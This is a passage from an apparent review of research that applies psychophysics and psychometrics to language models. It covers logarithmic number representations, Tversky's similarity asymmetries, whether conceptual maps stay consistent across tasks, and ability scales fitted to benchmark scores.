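A language model does roughly the same amount of computation for every token, so it has no reaction time that could show which comparisons are hard. Shah and colleagues instead measured the similarity of hidden states, assuming that the more similar the states for two numbers, the longer it would take to tell the numbers apart. They calculated the cosine similarity of every pair of numbers from 1 to 9 in six older models, including BERT and GPT-2. A straight line relating similarity to the distance between the numbers explained about 95% of the variation, and an exponential curve relating similarity to their ratio explained about 79%. The size effect, in which numbers the same distance apart are harder to tell apart when they are larger, was strong only for digits (84%, compared with 52% to 60% for number words).

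These figures overstate the fit for distance and size, because the researchers first averaged all the pairs with the same distance or the same smaller number, leaving only eight points to fit. When they used MDS to place the numbers on a line, the positions had an average correlation of only 0.56 with a logarithmic scale. The models also never had to compare anything, so the study shows that their hidden states are arranged in a way that could produce the three effects, but not that the effects occur in the models' answers.

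The arrangement can also change with context. In *The Representational Geometry of Number*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) put the numbers into sentences about counting, comparing and arithmetic. The distance and ratio effects held across these tasks in models with up to 7 billion parameters. In a Qwen model trained for mathematics, however, the size effect appeared in sentences about one number being greater than another, but not in sentences about one being smaller.

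Researchers can also measure how a model's accuracy depends on the ratio. If the model makes too few errors for that, they can measure the gap between its scores for the two possible answers, assuming that easier comparisons produce wider gaps.

### A preregistered test of Weber's law

In *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, Cacioli (2026) combined these approaches and fixed the hypotheses and pass criteria before collecting data. The study tests efficient coding, the theory that a system with limited capacity should make its finest distinctions among the values it encounters most often. When small values are much more common than large ones, the best scale under this theory is roughly logarithmic. In six million whole numbers from web pages, the frequency of a number *n* was proportional to *n* to the power −0.77, which makes 10 about six times as common as 100. Language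 models learn from similar text, but they don't have a brain's limits on energy and firing rates.

The two main models were instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) and Mistral (7 billion). Cacioli placed 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000, 19 durations from a second to a year, and 14 distances from a metre to 1,000 kilometres in short sentences and recorded the models' hidden states. Cacioli then used RSA to test whether the distances between hidden states matched |*x* − *y*| or |log *x* − log *y*| more closely.

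The logarithmic version fitted better than the linear one in all 96 combinations of two models, three domains and 16 later layers, with correlations from 0.68 to 0.96. For numbers in Llama's best layers, its correlation was 0.93 to 0.96, compared with 0.51 to 0.69 for the linear version. These results are strong evidence against even spacing but weaker evidence for a logarithm in particular, because, as Cacioli acknowledges, the method cannot distinguish a logarithm from other smooth compressions. A power curve fitted the durations better than a logarithm in 13 of 32 cases.

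Cacioli presents the result as resolving a conflict with *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* (Zhu, Dai and Sui, 2024). But the probes in that paper predicted the logarithm of each number, so "linearly" describes the probes rather than the spacing of the numbers.

A more serious rival explanation is that models encode numbers digit by digit. Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, found a circular code for each digit that influenced answers more than earlier codes for magnitude did, though they allow that several codes may coexist. Cacioli found that the number of digits explained only 8% to 15% of the variation in distances, compared with 55% to 63% for the logarithm of the magnitude. This control accounts for how many digits a number has but not which digits they are. All but two of the 26 numbers have just one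 nonzero digit, so they are poorly suited to detecting a digit-by-digit code.

### From internal distances to answers

Comparing numerals was too easy to give a threshold, since Llama got 99.9% right. Cacioli therefore asked which of two differently worded quantities, such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight", was larger. The table includes a Qwen model that Cacioli added after registering the study, and this model also had logarithmic distances between numbers.

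| | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on numbers | 78.5% | 74.8% | 83.9% |
| Weber fraction | 0.201 | 0.529 | 0.179 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.039 to 0.360 | Not reported | 0.037 to 1.533 |
| Accuracy on durations | 47.9% | 47.1% | Not tested |
| Accuracy on distances | 49.7% | 50.0% | Not tested |

Llama's Weber fraction is within the range Cacioli gives for people, 0.10 to 0.25, but Mistral's is not. Mistral's accuracy also depended more on the absolute difference than on the ratio. The plan required both models to pass, so the hypothesis that they would follow Weber's law failed.

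Llama's resemblance to people is also weaker than its Weber fraction suggests. The confidence interval is wide, and Llama's accuracy rose only from 75.2% at a ratio of 1.05 to 89.2% at a ratio of 3, while a noisy logarithmic scale with the same Weber fraction predicts a rise from about 57% to almost 100%. Llama may have converted most of the phrases exactly and failed on the others regardless of the ratio, which is a different process from confusing two similar magnitudes.

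Mistral scored 50.0% on a control task with pairs of numerals because it chose by position. Cacioli concluded that its instruction tuning had not given it a working way to compare numbers. But Mistral compared numerals with 99.4% accuracy in another part of the same study, and with at least 99.9% accuracy in Cacioli's study of digit boundaries, so the prompt is a more likely cause of the failure than an inability to compare numbers.

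Both models performed at chance when comparing durations and distances, even though their hidden states for these magnitudes were also logarithmic. But the questions mixed units, for example by asking whether a year is longer than 200 days. Cacioli found that the hidden states for equal magnitudes in different units were less alike than those for different magnitudes in the same unit. The registered plan required a repeat with a single unit in that case, but Cacioli did not run it. The models may therefore have failed to convert units, and might have compared the durations correctly if the units had matched.

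The units also make the internal result harder to interpret. Seconds, minutes, hours and days are ordered by size. If a model grouped phrases by unit and kept neighbouring units close together, the distances would look roughly logarithmic even if the model had no common scale of duration.

### Spacing and noise

Weber's law depends on noise as well as spacing. When people or animals estimate a magnitude, the spread of their estimates grows in proportion to it. Cacioli (2026), in *Same Geometry, Opposite Noise*, measured how much a language model's hidden states for each number *n* varied across five sentences, and modeled this spread as proportional to *n*^α. If the models behaved like people and animals, α would be 1. Along the direction that best captured magnitude, α was between −0.09 and −0.21, so larger numbers had less spread. Numbers that are more common in text had more spread (a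 correlation of about 0.84), probably because they appear in more varied contexts. Cacioli concluded that language models lack the noise pattern of biological systems.

This comparison mixes two scales. People's spread is proportional in ordinary units, but the models' spread is measured on an axis that is already roughly logarithmic. A constant spread on a logarithmic axis is a proportional spread in ordinary units, and in general an exponent of α on the logarithmic axis becomes about 1 + α in ordinary units. Llama's exponent of −0.19 therefore becomes about 0.81, so its spread does grow with the number, but somewhat more slowly than in proportion. The models do depart from the human pattern, but much less than the title suggests. As Cacioli notes, variation across five sentences is also only a rough substitute for noise.

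### Which layers affect the answer

Cacioli tested whether the logarithmic structure influences comparisons by identifying a direction in the hidden states that tracked log magnitude and shifting the states along it while the model compared two quantities. The registered test used numerals, and the models' near-perfect accuracy left almost no room for an effect. Cacioli then repeated the test with the harder questions as an exploratory analysis.

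In Llama's layer 5, where the logarithmic structure was still modest, the largest shift changed the probability of an answer by 2.8 percentage points on average, about four times as much as shifts in random directions. In layer 23, where the structure was clearest, the effect was only 1.2 times that of a random direction. The layers differed much less in Mistral, where the effect was 2.9 times that of a random direction in an early layer and 2.3 times in the layer with the clearest structure.

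The later layers may still be relevant, because Cacioli altered only one straight direction. These layers may use magnitude in a more complicated way or after the comparison is complete. The direction is also uncertain, because with 4,096 values per hidden state and only 26 numbers, a probe can fit the data perfectly in every layer. All the models in the study have fewer than 10 billion parameters.

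### Number concepts or number writing

Categorical perception means that people tell two items apart more easily when the items lie on opposite sides of a category boundary. The best-known example is speech, where listeners hear a gradually changing sound as first one consonant and then another. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, also by Cacioli, looked for the same pattern at 10 and 100, where numbers gain a digit. It compared plain logarithmic distance with a version that adds a fixed amount at the boundary:

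*d*(*x*, *y*) = |ln *x* − ln *y*| + *b*

Here *b* is 1 if the two numbers differ in digit count and 0 otherwise. The version with *b* fitted better in all the main layers of all six models. The average gain in correlation was 0.02 to 0.09 at the 10 boundary and 0.16 to 0.48 at the 100 boundary. An arbitrary boundary at 15 gave no gain, and one at 150 gave very little.

The effect probably comes from written notation rather than number concepts, because nothing special happens to a quantity when it passes 10. A boundary between cold and hot temperatures, which is meaningful but does not change the number of digits, gave no gain, though that boundary is vague even for people. Llama showed the effect despite encoding both 9 and 10 as single tokens, so the effect does not require a change in the number of tokens. Number words would test this explanation more directly, since "ten" does not have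 an extra digit, but the study used only numerals. People's reaction times also jump at boundaries between tens, so an influence of notation does not by itself distinguish the models from people.

Four of the models compared numerals almost perfectly, so Cacioli used the gap between their scores for the two answers in place of reaction time. In all four, the gap was wider for pairs that crossed the boundary between one-digit and two-digit numbers (8.39 versus 7.77 in Llama). Notation therefore affects the models' output, as it did when shared digits raised similarity ratings. When Cacioli asked whether a number had one digit or two, only Gemma and Qwen changed their answer at or near 10, although the other models' hidden states reflected the boundary.

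### Years and a point of reference

Time can be a position as well as a duration. Li, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *The Other Mind*, had 12 models rate the similarity of every pair of years from 1525 to 2524. They proposed that models judge years by their distance from a reference year, *R*, which they set at 2025. For two years on the same side of *R*, the formula is

*d*(*i*, *j*) = |ln|*R* − *i*| − ln|*R* − *j*||

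For years on opposite sides, the two logarithms are added. By this formula, 2015 and 2005 are as far apart as 1825 and 1625.

The formula predicted the ratings better than plain logarithmic distance or edit distance for six of the 12 models. It explained 58% of the variation for Llama 3.1 70B and 54% for GPT-4o, but less than 4% for one small Qwen model. Li and colleagues also estimated the reference year without the formula, by finding where neighbouring years received the lowest similarity ratings. Five models gave fairly clear estimates, ranging from 2010 for Llama 3.1 70B to 2024 for GPT-4o.

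Li and colleagues interpret the pattern as a subjective sense of the present that larger models develop spontaneously. But the formula places 2015 farther from 2035 (4.6) than from 1525 (3.9), so part of its success may come from a simple division between past and future. The formula was also the best predictor for GPT-4o when the prompt described the same items as numbers instead of years, perhaps because numbers in this range look like years.

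The models could have learned the pattern from how people write about different periods. Li and colleagues found a similar structure in separate models that convert text into vectors. The vectors for future years were especially alike, and the researchers suggest this is because texts describe few distinct events in the future. They also found neurons in larger models that were least active near the reference year, so the structure appears in the models' internal activity as well as in their ratings. They didn't test whether this structure affects how the models reason about dates.

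### Magnitudes that models encode but compare wrongly

In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) asked models questions such as "Which is larger, 5.7 × 10² or 580?" Models compared two numbers in the same notation with 100% accuracy. When the notations differed, seven open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters scored 50% to 70%, and even GPT-4.1 reached only 94%. Yet a linear probe on the open models' hidden states identified the larger number 93.5% to 98.9% of the time.

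Some of the models' wrong answers had little to do with magnitude. The prompt contained one worked example, and Llama 2 always chose the position of the correct answer in that example. Using up to five examples improved every model's performance, but the small models still performed at about chance when the numbers were within 7% of each other.

The comparison between probes and answers is uneven because the probes learned from 8,000 labelled pairs, while the models saw one example. When Yuchi and colleagues trained the models on the same 8,000 pairs, average accuracy rose from 57% to 92%, close to the probes' 96%. Most of the original gap therefore reflects a lack of practice at the task. Also training the models to encode the comparison more clearly in their hidden states raised the average to 95%, although it slightly lowered Llama 3.1's score. This suggests that a better internal encoding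 can help a model answer, but the researchers did not alter the encoding while a model was answering, so they could not show how the model uses it.

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, examined how further training changes the link between encoding and answers. Six base models and their trained versions judged whether people or AI had written German texts. Laubrock measured their sensitivity with a standard formula from psychophysics:

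*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*H* is the share of AI texts that a model calls AI, *F* is the share of human texts that it calls AI, and *z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve. If *H* is 40% and *F* is 60%, *d*′ is −0.51. A general reluctance to answer "AI" would lower both shares, but it would not make *d*′ negative. A negative value means that the model treats some evidence of AI writing as evidence of human writing, or the reverse.

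Probes separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' answers did not, and often ranked the texts in reverse. Further training lowered *d*′ by 0.34 on average, but raised it for judging whether negated statements were true. Probes could already distinguish true negated statements from false ones almost perfectly in every base model, and further training led several of the models to use this information in their answers.

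A threshold measured from a model's answers can therefore change between versions even if the model encodes magnitude the same way. We cannot infer from a poor Weber fraction that the encoding is poor, or from a clear logarithmic scale in the hidden states that the model can compare two durations.

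## Whether judgements stay consistent across order, wording and task

Anyone who draws a map that gives each concept one position assumes that "violin" is as far from "cello" as "cello" is from "violin", and that a different task would produce much the same map. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people's judgements can change when the order of comparison is reversed. A language model's judgements could violate either assumption, and its answers can also change with details of the prompt unrelated to the concepts.

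### Tversky's objections to distance

Every distance *d* obeys three rules, which Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, compared with the way people judge likeness:

- Minimality: *d*(*a*, *a*) = 0, so everything is equally similar to itself.
- Symmetry: *d*(*a*, *b*) = *d*(*b*, *a*).
- The triangle inequality: *d*(*a*, *b*) + *d*(*b*, *c*) ≥ *d*(*a*, *c*), so a detour is never shorter than the direct route.

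Tversky thought similarity was plainly not symmetric. People say that an ellipse is like a circle, but not that a circle is like an ellipse, and they judge North Korea to be more similar to China than China is to North Korea. He also argued against the triangle inequality, pointing out that Jamaica is similar to Cuba because they are close together, and Cuba was similar to Russia because of its politics, but Jamaica and Russia are not similar at all.

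This last example raises doubts about the rule but does not refute it, because a rating scale has no natural zero. Dissimilarities of 1, 1 and 5 break the triangle inequality, but adding 3 to each gives 4, 4 and 8, which satisfy it.

Tversky proposed replacing distance with a comparison of features. If *A* and *B* are the sets of features that a person considers for items *a* and *b*, their similarity is

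S(*a*, *b*) = θ*f*(*A* ∩ *B*) − α*f*(*A* − *B*) − β*f*(*B* − *A*)

The three terms cover the features both items have, those only *a* has and those only *b* has. The function *f* measures how prominent the features are, and the weights θ, α and β depend on the task. Tversky expected people who are asked how similar *a* is to *b* to focus on *a*, which makes α larger than β.

Suppose the features that North Korea and China share are worth 6, those only North Korea has are worth 2, and those only China has are worth 5, because people know more about China. If shared features have a weight of 1, features only the first country has a weight of α = 0.8, and features only the second has a weight of β = 0.2, the similarity of North Korea to China is 6 − 1.6 − 1 = 3.4, while that of China to North Korea is 6 − 4 − 0.4 = 1.6. The asymmetry disappears if the two countries are equally prominent or if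 α equals β.

In *Studies of Similarity*, Tversky and Gati tested whether similarity ratings depend on the order of the items, using 21 pairs of countries. Two groups of 77 students rated the pairs from 1 to 20, and one group saw each pair in the opposite order from the other. The similarity of North Korea to China averaged just over 14, and that of China to North Korea 13.13. Across all the pairs, ratings were 0.42 points higher when the less prominent country came first. Some pairs showed the opposite effect. The similarity of Japan to the Philippines averaged 12.37, and that of the Philippines to Japan just under 12.

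The average gap between the two directions of comparison is 0.42 on a 20-point scale, which would hardly change a map. No map can represent the gap, however, because the distance between two points is the same in both directions. The cosine similarity of two hidden states has the same limitation. Ku and colleagues note that Tversky's criticisms therefore also apply to AI systems that represent information as vectors.

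### The order effect in eight language models

Uprety, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Context Effects in Similarity Judgements in Large Language Models*, gave the same 21 pairs of countries to eight models, including GPT-4 and several versions of Llama. They used four temperatures and three wordings: "assess the degree to which A is similar to B", "is A similar to B?" and "how similar are A and B?" For each of the 96 combinations of model, temperature and wording, they presented the two orders in separate prompts and tested whether scores were higher when the less prominent country came first. They also put both orders into a single prompt, expecting that a person would then score both the same. They counted a combination as human-like if it showed the order effect with separate prompts and no significant difference within a single prompt.

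The paper reports nine human-like combinations, but its table lists only eight. Even if no model had this tendency, about five of the 96 combinations would pass the order test by chance at the 5% level used. The *p*-values in the table range from 0.017 to 0.046, whereas a standard correction for 96 tests would require a value below about 0.0005. GPT-4 counted as human-like with one wording at one temperature.

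Uprety and colleagues acknowledge that the models mostly do not show significant asymmetry. Reversing the order of the countries often changed a model's score, but seldom in a consistent direction. The study is therefore better evidence that order affects the models' scores than that the models show the human asymmetry.

Even a significant result would have had two possible explanations. In "assess the degree to which North Korea is similar to China", North Korea is both the subject of the comparison and the first country named. A model might give extra weight to the features of the subject, as Tversky thought people do, or to whatever comes first in the prompt. Either bias would lower the score when China comes first.

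Asking "how similar are A and B?" can separate the two explanations, because the question names A and B in an order without comparing one to the other. By Tversky and Gati's reasoning, such a question should remove the asymmetry but not a position bias. Three of the eight combinations in the table used this wording, two with Mistral 7B and one with Llama 2 70B. If those results aren't due to chance, they look like position bias.

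A tester could also name the referent first, as in "Consider China. How similar is North Korea to it?" A human-like asymmetry would then raise the score and a position bias would lower it. Putting both orders in one prompt is less useful, because a model that has just written one score can repeat it.

Order can have much larger effects when a model answers whole questionnaires. In *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?* (2026), models received a simulated person's score on one questionnaire and generated that person's score on another. The researchers correlated the two scores across the simulated people, then swapped the questionnaires and repeated the test. Among real people the correlation has no direction, so the two results should match.

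Across 27 pairs of questionnaires, the results with one score first correlated with the results in the reverse order at 0.67 to 0.72 in Gemma 4 (31 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 (70 billion), but at only 0.139 in Qwen 3.8 (27 billion). In the Qwen model, empathy and conscientiousness correlated at +0.629 when the empathy score came first and at −0.413 when the conscientiousness score came first. The models were simulating other people rather than comparing concepts, but the result shows that strong order effects still occur in recent models.

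### Three tasks for the same thirty concepts

Tversky's objections concern answers to a single kind of question. Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023), in *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models*, asked whether different kinds of question lead to the same map. They chose 15 tools and 15 reptiles and amphibians, and estimated how people organise them in three ways:

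- Features: Dutch-speaking students in Belgium listed properties of each item, and four raters judged which properties applied to which items.
- Triplets: 18 American online workers made 3,600 choices about which of two words was closer in meaning to a third.
- Ratings: ten American online workers rated all 435 pairs from 1 to 7.

GPT-3, which OpenAI had released in 2020, then did the same tasks. For the features, it listed properties of each item, 580 in total, and then answered yes or no to whether each item had each property. The table shows how much of the variation in one map the other could explain.

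| Tasks compared | People | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Features and triplets | 96% | 72% |
| Features and ratings | 84% | Less than 50% |
| Triplets and ratings | 72% | Less than 50% |

The human maps agreed even though the data came from different tasks, languages and countries. Suresh and colleagues concluded that people have robust concepts and language models have brittle ones. But most of GPT-3's inconsistency comes from its ratings. The maps from its features and triplets agreed with each other as well as the maps from people's triplets and ratings did, and each explained 69% to 89% of the variation in the human maps. The map from its ratings explained only 14% to 51%.

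The human figures may also make people's concepts look more stable than they are. Tools and reptiles are so different that the gap between them dominates the human maps, which show comparatively little structure within each group. Someone who knew only which items were alive would produce fairly consistent maps. A stricter test would compare the arrangement of the reptiles alone. The human ratings were also averaged over ten people, while GPT-3 apparently rated each pair once.

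Two other models, FLAN-T5 XXL and FLAN-UL2, did only the triplets and ratings, and some of their answers suggest that they had trouble with the task itself. Both answered that a shovel was more similar to an alligator than to a spanner. Asked whether a caiman or a crocodile was closer to a shovel, FLAN-UL2 answered "Dangerous".

Nobody appears to have repeated the three-task comparison with newer models, so it is unknown whether the finding still holds. When Suresh and colleagues had some of the models reason step by step, the models' maps came closer to the human ones, but only some models became more consistent across tasks. A later comparison of 77 models by the same group (Studdiford and colleagues) used only one task.

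Other later studies address the question only indirectly. *AI-enhanced semantic feature norms for 786 concepts* (2025) used AI to expand feature lists written by people, then used the expanded lists to predict people's triplet choices. On triplets chosen because the original and expanded lists made different predictions, people's choices matched the expanded lists 86.2% of the time. AI-expanded feature lists can predict human triplet choices well, but the study did not compare two tasks within one model.

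*Psychological Imagination Networks Show Cross-Population Centrality and Clustering Alignment in Humans* (2025) found that people's answers to questionnaires about imagination had a similar structure in different populations, but language models did not reproduce it. This failure resembles the 2023 result. The paper limits its conclusion to knowledge grounded in experience, because models do well on sensory similarity tasks.

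### When the format hides the knowledge

GPT-3's poor ratings may reflect the difficulty of using a number scale. Developmental psychologists use the term "task demands" for difficulties in a test that are unrelated to the ability it is meant to measure. Babies of six to nine months, for example, look towards objects that someone names long before they can say the names, so a test that required speech would miss what they know.

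Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, tested whether auxiliary demands affect weaker models more, as they do younger children. They gave 13 base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters the same material in a harder and an easier format. For reasoning problems, the models had to generate the answer in the harder format but only had to assign the correct answer a higher probability than the alternatives in the easier one. For word prediction and grammar, the researchers asked an explicit question in the harder format and read the models' probabilities directly in the easier one.

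In one problem, a chair and a coat together cost $13, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. In the easier format, a model passes if it assigns a higher probability to "$1.50" as the price of the coat than to the tempting answer "$3". In the harder format, it has to produce "$1.50" itself, and it can fail by writing something other than these two answers.

For most of the comparisons, Hu and Frank measured the effect of the format as a difference in log-odds:

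demand gap = ln(*p*ₑ / (1 − *p*ₑ)) − ln(*p*ₕ / (1 − *p*ₕ))

Here *p*ₑ and *p*ₕ are the shares of correct answers in the easier and the harder format. A small model that scores 70% and 20% has a gap of 2.23, while a larger one that scores 90% and 80% has a gap of 0.81.

The gap shrank significantly as models grew in three of the four areas tested. The exception was problems with a tempting wrong answer, such as the one about the coat, where larger models strongly preferred the tempting answer. The Pythia family of models showed little change with size in several tests. Tests on versions of a 7-billion-parameter model saved during training showed that the easier formats revealed its abilities earlier in training than the harder ones.

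Later results mostly fit this account. Linhardt and colleagues tested small models whose hidden states were human-like, but the models' triplet answers did not reflect this. A format that is hard for a weak model may still work better for a strong model, as Song and colleagues found for questions about grammar.

By Hu and Frank's standard, a triplet question is moderately demanding. It limits the possible answers, but the model still has to understand the question and name one of the options. A rating also requires the model to use the scale consistently across hundreds of separate prompts. If these demands caused most of GPT-3's inconsistency, the three maps should agree much better in today's models, provided those models have no trouble with any of the formats.

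### Judging by kind or by size

Testers sometimes want a model's answers to change. Ku and colleagues describe similarity as "ambiguous by design", since the question leaves open which properties count. An orange is like a banana because both are fruit, and like a tennis ball because they are similar in size. In *Evaluating Steering Techniques using Human Similarity Judgments*, Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models can switch between such ways of judging, and whether their similarity maps then change as people's do.

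The study used 46 roughly round objects, 25 made by people and 21 fruits or vegetables. The two groups had similar ranges of sizes, so knowing an object's kind gave almost no information about its size. Three models made 2,500 triplet choices in each condition. The prompt told them to judge by kind, to judge by size, or simply to choose the most similar item. The table gives the correlations between the models' maps and two human maps, one from judgements of kind and one from judgements of size.

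| Model | Human kind map, neutral prompt | Human kind map, "kind" prompt | Human size map, neutral prompt | Human size map, "size" prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 27 billion parameters | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 2.5, 14 billion | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.34 |

The models judged mainly by kind when given no further instruction. A map drawn from a neutral question therefore shows which properties a model emphasises by default, and the model may still hold a great deal of information about the others. The study has no human answers to the neutral question, so it is unclear whether people would also judge mainly by kind.

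Telling the models to judge by size made their choices more accurate but did not reliably make their maps more human-like. One possible reason is that people judging size still group fruit with fruit to some extent, while a model that follows the instruction strictly does not. The results from the neutral prompts offer some support for this, because the models mostly judged by kind, yet their maps correlated at 0.50 to 0.57 with the human size map. Some of that agreement could also arise by chance when one map is fitted to another.

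The researchers also tried to switch the models' way of judging by changing their hidden states and leaving the prompt neutral. They used three techniques:

- Task vectors: copying a hidden state from a prompt with worked examples into one without them.
- Difference in means: adding the average difference between the hidden states for two contrasting sets of examples.
- Sparse autoencoders: using a separate network to split the hidden states into simpler features, then strengthening one of those.

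All three techniques produced less accurate choices than a plain instruction did. They also produced less human-like maps for kind. For size, instructions had no clear advantage in producing human-like maps, and the only significant match among the three techniques was 0.56, from sparse autoencoders in the smaller Gemma model.

These results show that a model's triplet choices can change systematically with the instruction. They are less informative about unintended changes, because each triplet appeared in only one order. Studdiford and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and explain that the human participants also saw only one order.

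### Noise or several structures

If a model's maps differ between tasks, it may have one stable structure that some tasks measure badly, or it may build a new structure for each context. Suresh and colleagues lean towards the second view. They cite theories in which human behaviour across many tasks draws on a common "core" of knowledge that is relatively insulated from context. But a language model computes its vector for each word partly from the surrounding text, so they doubt that any word has a meaning for the model outside a context.

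However, concept vectors can change with context and still keep the same relations to one another. For example, if a new prompt shifted every vector by the same amount, the distances between them would not change. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) suggests that concepts are stable because the relations among their context-dependent representations remain consistent, and flexible because the transformations between contexts carry meaningful information.

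The structure that Xu and colleagues found in Llama's hidden states was also stable once the prompt contained enough examples. But they used the same task in every prompt, so the result does not show that the structure would remain stable if the task changed.

Sensitivity to context does not distinguish language models from people either. Tversky thought that people know far more about any object than they can use at once, and that they select a short list of relevant features for each task. Tversky and Gati showed one consequence by giving students 20 choices between a pair of well-known countries and a pair of lesser-known ones. Thirty students picked the more similar pair each time, and another 30 picked the more different pair.

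In one group, 67% of people said that West and East Germany were more similar than Ceylon and Nepal, while 70% of the other group said that they were more different. On average, the shares choosing the well-known pair in the two groups added up to 113.5%, but they would add up to 100% if difference were simply the opposite of similarity. Tversky and Gati explain this by proposing that people pay more attention to shared features when they judge similarity than when they judge difference. People know more features of famous countries, both shared and distinctive, so a famous pair can seem both more similar and more different.

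People's probability judgements also shift with the question. Ku and colleagues report that the probabilities people give for related events systematically break the rules of probability, and that GPT-4's do so in a similar way. It is therefore useful to compare how much people's and models' judgements change under the same conditions, and whether the changes follow a pattern.

Repeated measurements would go a long way towards separating noise from context-dependent structure. Random error limits how closely any two measurements can agree. If *R*₁ and *R*₂ are the reliabilities of two tasks, the observed and true correlations between them are related by

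*r*²(observed) = *r*²(true) × *R*₁ × *R*₂

Suppose GPT-3's triplet map had a reliability of 0.90 and its ratings 0.55. Two maps of the same structure would share only 0.90 × 0.55 = 49.5% of their variation, and noise alone could explain the low agreement. If the ratings' reliability were 0.95 instead, the limit would be 86%, and noise could not explain it. (The formula is only approximate for the measure that Suresh and colleagues used.) Suresh and colleagues report that GPT-3's triplet map predicted 78% of held-out choices, compared with 75% for people, so its triplet choices were not unusually noisy. But they don't report the reliability of its ratings, which is needed to judge whether noise explains the low agreement.

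Repetitions of a prompt should vary the order of the options and the wording, because a fixed habit such as favouring the first option also produces consistent answers when the prompt is identical.

A tester could draw a map from a model's answers to one wording, then use it to predict new answers to that wording and to another. If the model has a single structure and the two wordings are equally noisy, the map should predict both sets equally well. If the model builds a structure for each context, the map should better predict answers to the wording it was drawn from. People would have to take the same test for comparison, since their judgements would probably show some of this effect too.

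Hidden states can help explain why a model's answers disagree across tasks. If the relations among them stay the same from one task to another while the answers diverge, the problem probably lies in how the model turns what it encodes into an answer. Schiekiera and colleagues found evidence of this in one pair of tasks, where forced choices matched the same hidden states much better than free associations did. At least part of the disagreement between those two tasks therefore likely comes from free association being a poorer measure, rather than from the models having a different set of concepts for each task.

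## Ability scales built from test performance

Unlike most similarity judgements, the questions in an ability test have right answers, and psychometricians infer a person's ability from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Developers routinely give language models thousands of such questions, in collections called benchmarks, and report the percentage correct. But the percentage depends on how hard the questions are, and success on one set of mathematics questions doesn't prove that a model has a general ability in mathematics.

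### Separating ability from difficulty

Item response theory places the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question on a common scale. In one standard version, the probability of a right answer is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

Here θ is the test-taker's ability and *b* is the question's difficulty. The discrimination, *a*, controls how sharply the chance of success rises as ability passes difficulty. With an ability of 1, a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1.5, the chance of success is 82%. If the difficulty were 2, the chance would be 18%. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is always 50%. With a discrimination of 1, the formula is the Bradley–Terry model, except that it compares a test-taker with a question instead of comparing two items.

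The formula needs another term for multiple-choice questions, because a test-taker who knows nothing can still guess. If *c* is the chance of guessing correctly, the probability of a correct answer becomes *c* plus (1 − *c*) times the value above. With five options, the 82% rises to 85%.

A program estimates all these numbers together from a table of right and wrong answers. Right answers to questions with high discrimination count for more, so two models with the same percentage correct can get different ability estimates. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) point out that the method can't predict performance on a question that wasn't in the table, and that all the estimates may change if the set of test-takers changes.

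### Factors behind benchmark scores

Factor analysis starts from the correlations between tests. If models that do well on one mathematics test also do well on another, but not especially well on history, the two mathematics tests may have a common cause. The method looks for a small number of unobserved variables, called factors, that would produce the observed correlations:

score = loading₁ × factor₁ + loading₂ × factor₂ + … + error

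A loading is the weight of a factor in a test. With a single factor and standardised scores, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings, so loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 give a correlation of 0.56. Researchers name a factor by looking at which tests have high loadings on it, and the name is their interpretation.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) uses factors to look for convergent and discriminant evidence that benchmarks measure what their names suggest. If every benchmark correlates equally with every other, the scores only show that some models do better on benchmarks in general.

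Earlier studies disagreed about how many factors there are. Burnell and colleagues found three in 29 models, while Ilić and Gignac found a general factor that accounted for 66% of the variation in scores across 591 models. Kearns suspected that this general factor was largely a stand-in for model size, because larger models do better on almost everything. Researchers describe this pattern with scaling laws, which predict performance from model size or the amount of computation used in training.

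Kearns therefore combined the two approaches. Each factor in the combined model depends partly on the logarithm of a language model's parameter count, and scores rise with the factors along an S-shaped curve like the one in item response theory. The data were the scores of 4,395 open models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard.

Ordinary factor analysis gave one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variation the tasks shared. The combined model gave three substantial factors, which accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. The first had high loadings on simple tasks, such as counting objects, and scores on it rose at small model sizes. The second covered tasks such as detecting sarcasm and judging causes. The third covered tasks with many steps, such as tracking objects as people swap them, and mainly the largest models scored high on it.

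Kearns concludes that the general factor was illusory and that model size explains it, but replacing straight lines with S-shaped curves seems to have broken up the dominant factor. A version with the curve and no information about size gave almost the same three factors, with 41%, 37% and 14%. Adding size changed little, although it improved the balance between fit and complexity. Removing the effect of size from the scores lowered the average correlation between tasks only from 0.64 to 0.48, so even among models of equal size, those that do well on one task tend to do well on others.

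To test prediction, Kearns left out each task in turn and estimated the factors from the other 18. Kearns then fitted the relationship between the factors and the omitted task using the 80% of models that scored lowest on it, and used that fit to predict the scores of the top 20%. The average squared error, on a transformed scale, was 1.16 for the combined model, 1.47 for principal component analysis and 3.56 for size alone. Principal component analysis is a simpler way of summarising scores that does not account for error in individual tests.

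A model's scores on other tasks are thus a much better guide than its size. The gain over principal component analysis is less certain, because it was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.64) and a single task about working out people's schedules accounts for about 70% of it.

### Rating what each question demands

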